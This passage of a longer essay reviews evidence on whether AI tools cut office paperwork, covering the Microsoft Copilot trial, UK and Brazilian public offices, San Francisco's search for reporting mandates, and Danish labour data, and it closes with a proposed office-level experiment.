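A company that stops asking for a report saves the time people spent writing and reading it. Most of the savings researchers have measured are smaller and come from people doing the same paperwork faster. Doctors with AI scribes, for example, save about sixteen minutes a day. A large experiment in ordinary offices found the same kind of savings, mainly in email.

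### Email, documents and meetings

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing software. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers, about half of whom were randomly chosen to receive Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded how long people in both groups spent on each activity over six months, so the results do not rely on workers' memory.

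| Activity | Change among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks |
|---|---|
| Time on email | −3.6 hours a week (31%) |
| Time to finish a document | 5–25% shorter |
| Number of documents written | No significant change |
| Time in meetings | No significant change |

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on more than 6,000 of these workers, put the time saved on documents at 12%. It also found that Copilot users replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, so they had not saved time by leaving more emails unanswered.

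About one in ten workers never opened the tool, and in the last two months only 37% used it in a given week. Across everyone who received a licence, the tool saved an average of 1.3 hours a week on email, or 11% of the 11.7 hours that a typical worker used to spend on it. A firm thinking of buying licences for all its staff should expect a saving closer to 1.3 hours than to 3.6.

Part of the saving may also come from how the software measures email. It counts a pause of less than 15 minutes between messages as email time, so six messages opened ten minutes apart count as most of an hour, while the same six read in a row might count as 12 minutes. Copilot users did start to handle email in longer blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week for concentrated work, but they may not have spent 31% less time reading and replying.

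These workers did not write measurably more documents, which is evidence against the quick rebound that critics of AI would expect. But the typical Copilot user had only one close colleague who also had it, so hardly anyone was receiving large amounts of AI-written text. The researchers also could not see what the emails contained. If Copilot made a user's emails longer, her colleagues would have spent more time reading them. Some of those colleagues were in the comparison group, so their extra reading would have made Copilot's measured time saving larger.

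People used Copilot most in meetings, usually to summarise what others had said, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues point out that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The earlier report suggests that if summaries make meetings more useful, people may also move more work into them, for example by holding more brainstorming sessions. That would be a rebound in meetings, although the additional sessions might be worthwhile.

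### Civil servants and programmers

Two British government trials of Copilot in late 2024 seem to contradict each other. In the larger one, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In the other, the Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive.

People in the larger trial estimated how much time they had saved, and METR's programmers had misjudged their own savings. In the smaller trial, the department also observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and made more mistakes. An official in the larger trial could truthfully report a quicker summary and still get no more done in a week. Both trials lasted only about three months, and current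 models are much better with spreadsheets.

AI can also change how people divide their time. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues studied programmers who run open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and improve. GitHub gave people who ran the most popular projects free access to its coding assistant, also called Copilot, so the researchers could compare, between 2022 and 2024, programmers who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out.

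Access to the assistant raised coding's share of programmers' activity by about 12% and cut project management's share by about 25%, for example from 20 of every 100 actions to 15. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people worked more on their own, so they presumably had less to coordinate.

This is close to the opposite of what Sassone saw when professionals took over their own clerical work. However, the share of project management would also fall if programmers did as much of it as before and wrote more code. The figures count actions rather than hours, and they exclude any extra time users spent waiting for answers to bug reports. The assistant of those years mostly completed lines of code, whereas later tools can write a whole feature and leave the programmer to supervise.

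### Two offices in Brazil

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two offices in Brazil's Federal District. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other checks contracts and spending in the department of economic development. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft documents, which people then reviewed.

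| | Health, 2023 | Health, 2024 (with AI) | Economic development, 2024 | Economic development, 2025 (with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days per case | 17.92 | 14.66 | 34 | 17 |
| Cases processed | 1,752 | 1,581 | 256 | 336 |

Neither example included a comparison office without AI. The health office also processed 10% fewer cases in 2024, which alone could explain the shorter time. If staff were busy 60% of the time in 2023, a 10% fall in cases would reduce the average wait by about 21%, by the same formula as for a review queue. That is slightly more than the 18% the office recorded. If staff were busier than that, as Gomes's account of weekend work suggests, the wait would have fallen further.

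Gomes adds up the days saved on each case and calculates that the health office gained enough capacity for 352 more cases a year. But a file that sits in an inbox for three days takes none of the staff's time, so a shorter wait does not directly add capacity.

The economic development office is stronger evidence, because it processed 31% more cases in half the time. But the office got new management and reorganised its work at the same time as it adopted AI, and Gomes accepts that he cannot separate the effects. He also designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report that the health office's figures come from.

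Both offices sent more documents to other people. The health office issued 214 advisory notices, up from 28, telling other departments how to prevent a problem from recurring. The economic development office's output rose from 251 documents to 419, or from 0.98 to 1.25 per case. The 419 documents included 122 technical reports with 286 recommendations, which managers don't have to follow.

Whether this is a success depends on what managers did with the reports. Gomes estimates that the recommendations could prevent losses of $1.1 million to $5.2 million, but the range comes from a model, not audited savings. Preventing even the lower amount would justify the time managers spent reading the reports. If they filed most of them unread, AI helped the office close its cases sooner but added to other people's paperwork.

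### Helping with a report or abolishing it

In all of these cases, the document was still required. Suppose a yearly report takes 40 hours to write and ten officials spend an hour each reading it, 50 hours in total. If AI cuts the writing to 10 hours, 20 hours of work remain, whereas abolishing the report would save all 50.

Faster writing also changes which reports an agency should abolish. A report with benefits worth 30 hours of work is wasteful if it takes 50 hours but worthwhile if it takes 20. An agency should therefore try the software before deciding whether to abolish a report, and it should count the time spent reading the report as well as writing it.

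Before an agency can abolish a legal requirement, it has to find it in the law. San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, which would take one person more than 1,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Stanford's RegLab built STARA, a tool that uses language models to search laws for a particular kind of provision. In San Francisco, it searched for any duty to write a report. City lawyers then reviewed the results and asked each department which reports it still needed.

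The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) gives the results of the search:

| Reports that San Francisco's laws require | Number |
|---|---|
| Total that the tool found | 528 |
| Reports that the city could change by ordinary legislation | 488 |
| Reports it proposed to abolish | 140 |
| Reports it proposed to combine, align or make less frequent | 34 |
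| Reports it proposed to leave alone | 314 |

This is a good use for an imperfect tool. If the software wrongly flags a passage, a lawyer loses a few minutes. If it misses one, an old rule stays on the books, as it would have anyway. The serious mistake would be to abolish something useful, and people decided what to abolish.

San Francisco's city attorney introduced the proposal in June 2025, and the Board of Supervisors adopted it more than a year later, on 21 July 2026, by seven votes to four. It eliminates some 140 reports, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

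The ordinance was 362 pages long, and the supervisors postponed a vote in June because several of them could not tell what it changed. Mission Local (2026) reports that Supervisor Myrna Melgar told the board, "I went home and I ran it through Claude." The board's clerk complained that the official summary left out some of the changes. She said she would send overly complex bills back to the city attorney to divide into smaller ones, which may have added a step to a process the project was meant to simplify.

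Some of the reports were useless. The director of public works, for example, had to report every two years on newspaper rack stands, even though the city had removed them all. Others were closer to Kaufman's treasured safeguards. The ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, and Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the yearly audit protected civil liberties. Mission Local (2026) reports that amendments restored several other duties, including a requirement that the police and the district attorney share data on domestic violence.

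The number of abolished reports overstates the hours saved, because departments had already stopped writing some of them. Abolishing those reports makes the law easier to read and means staff no longer break it, but it saves no time.

### The search in all fifty states

Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) searched 500 million words of law from all fifty US states for *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* and found the same problem on a larger scale. In California, the number of required reports grew by about 400% between 2000 and 2025, far faster than the number of state employees. About 30% of the state's recurring reports may never have been filed.

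Reports also differ widely in cost and use. One takes 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce, or about $250 an hour, which presumably covers more than salaries. Some reports get five downloads a year and others tens of thousands, regardless of what they cost. Downloads are a rough guide to value, since a report with five readers may be worth its cost if one of them is the legislator who writes the budget.

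Four Maryland agencies reviewed their own reports and recommended removing nearly 20% of them. They wanted to keep the rest, even though agencies have an interest in reporting less. Legislators may have more reason to complain, because Maryland's reports could take up to 14 weeks to read and the legislative session lasts 13 weeks, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

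In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state agencies to review their rules after a search of 18 million words with the RegLab's methods, according to Stanford Law School's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026). Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026) lists some of the targets, including rules that require faxes, several printed copies or ink signatures. California is turning some paper reports into online dashboards. These states have lists of candidates for reform but have not yet announced how many rules they have repealed.

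A single clean-up also doesn't stop new reports from accumulating. The RegLab has therefore drafted a model law under which each reporting duty expires unless legislators renew it. People tend to overlook removal as an option, but under this law a useless report disappears if everybody forgets about it. The drawback is that legislators have to keep renewing the useful ones. If San Francisco's 528 duties each lasted five years, the city would have to consider about two a week. The model law also requires agencies to keep simple records of what each report costs and who uses it, which would make most of those decisions quick.

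### Hours and earnings in Denmark

If AI were adding or removing large amounts of office work, people's working hours might change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such a change in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. The latest survey, from late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Denmark's statistics office linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

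Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 for two groups: chatbot users whose employers encouraged them, and similar people who did not use chatbots. They found no difference between the groups, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They compared changes because the chatbot users earned about 9% more than the non-users but had already earned more before ChatGPT's release.

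The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed no more or fewer people than other workplaces. This fits theories that an office absorbs the time it saves, although two years may be too short for managers to cut jobs.

An effect below 2% could still matter. In Denmark's standard 37-hour week, 2% is about 44 minutes, so the average user might be working half an hour more or less without it showing up in the results. The records also exclude any work that employers do not report.

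Although the totals stayed the same, the content of some jobs changed. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them.

| Type of new AI-related task | Share of such tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating content and ideas | 42% | A marketer prompts a chatbot for product descriptions |
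| Checking quality, ethics and compliance | 35% | A teacher looks for homework written by AI |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | A lawyer drafts a policy on using AI |

(The published shares are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Critics are right that AI creates some overhead, since it adds checking and compliance work. But if 17% of users have new tasks and about a third of those tasks are oversight, only around 6% of users have new oversight work. The survey counted kinds of task rather than hours, so it is unclear how much time this work takes. Much of the work of fitting AI into a workplace should shrink once policies exist and people know how to use the tools.

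Some of the new work fell on people who had never used a chatbot, whom a study of users alone would have missed. About 4% of all non-users, and 10% of those who were teachers, reported a heavier or different workload because of AI.

### Why the same hours can mean opposite things

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This explains how people can save time without working less, but it doesn't show whether the other tasks were useful.

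Official records contain a person's total hours, which are the sum of her main work and her administrative work. If the total is fixed, every hour that leaves one must go to the other. Consider a caseworker who has a 37-hour week and closes 50 cases in it. Three quite different things could happen after she starts using AI:

| | Main work | Administration | Cases closed | Administration per case |
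|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 hours | 12 hours | 50 | 14 minutes |
| AI removes paperwork | 28 hours | 9 hours | 56 | 10 minutes |
| AI adds paperwork | 22 hours | 15 hours | 44 | 20 minutes |
| AI adds paperwork but speeds up main work | 22 hours | 15 hours | 66 | 14 minutes |

Her employer would report 37 hours in every row. Her pay would probably be the same too, at least for a while, because few employers adjust a salary to the number of cases an employee closed last month. In the last row she does more paperwork in total but no more per case.

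The Danish result is therefore strong evidence against large changes in total hours by the end of 2024, but it provides almost no evidence about how workers divided those hours between their main work and paperwork.

The Danish figures are also two years old. Workers in 2023 and 2024 mostly typed questions into a chatbot and copied out the answers, while an AI agent can now carry out a multi-step task by itself. The closest evidence on newer tools comes from programming. At the software company that doubled its output by April 2026, longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Programmers have unusually good tools for checking their work, so this result may not apply to a benefits office.

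### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could settle much of this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen offices, having other offices wait a year, and comparing administrative hours per unit of finished work. The Copilot experiment selected individuals instead, so many of the people who read AI-assisted writing were in a different group from the people who wrote it. Assigning whole offices would keep most writers and their readers in the same group.

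For a few sample weeks, staff in both groups would keep diaries like the ones Sassone used, recording how much time they spent on main work and on administration, including in the evening. The diaries should count time spent checking a colleague's draft, repairing workslop and filling in forms about AI. If an office sends many documents to outsiders, such as insurers or claimants, the researchers would also need to ask some of those people to keep diaries.

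They would also have to define finished work so that nobody could increase it just by producing text. A benefits office might count claims that it decided correctly and did not have to reopen within six months. If administration per correct decision rose in the offices with AI compared with the others, critics would be right about those offices. If it fell, AI would have reduced their bureaucracy, even if they wrote more documents in total.

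The number of offices needed depends on how much they differ from each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

offices, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation between offices. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. Suppose administration takes up 30% of working time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between offices. Detecting a change of 2 points in that share would take 98 offices in each group. Measuring every office before the experiment starts would reduce the number, because each could then serve partly as its own comparison.

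An experiment with two hundred offices is large, but a national tax or benefits agency might have that many, and many agencies already introduce new software in stages. The agency would only need to choose the order of the offices by lottery and pay for the diaries. It should run the comparison for at least a year, since people need time to discover what else they could write. It should also record which model each office used each month, because the tools are improving rapidly and a year's average might not describe any of them.
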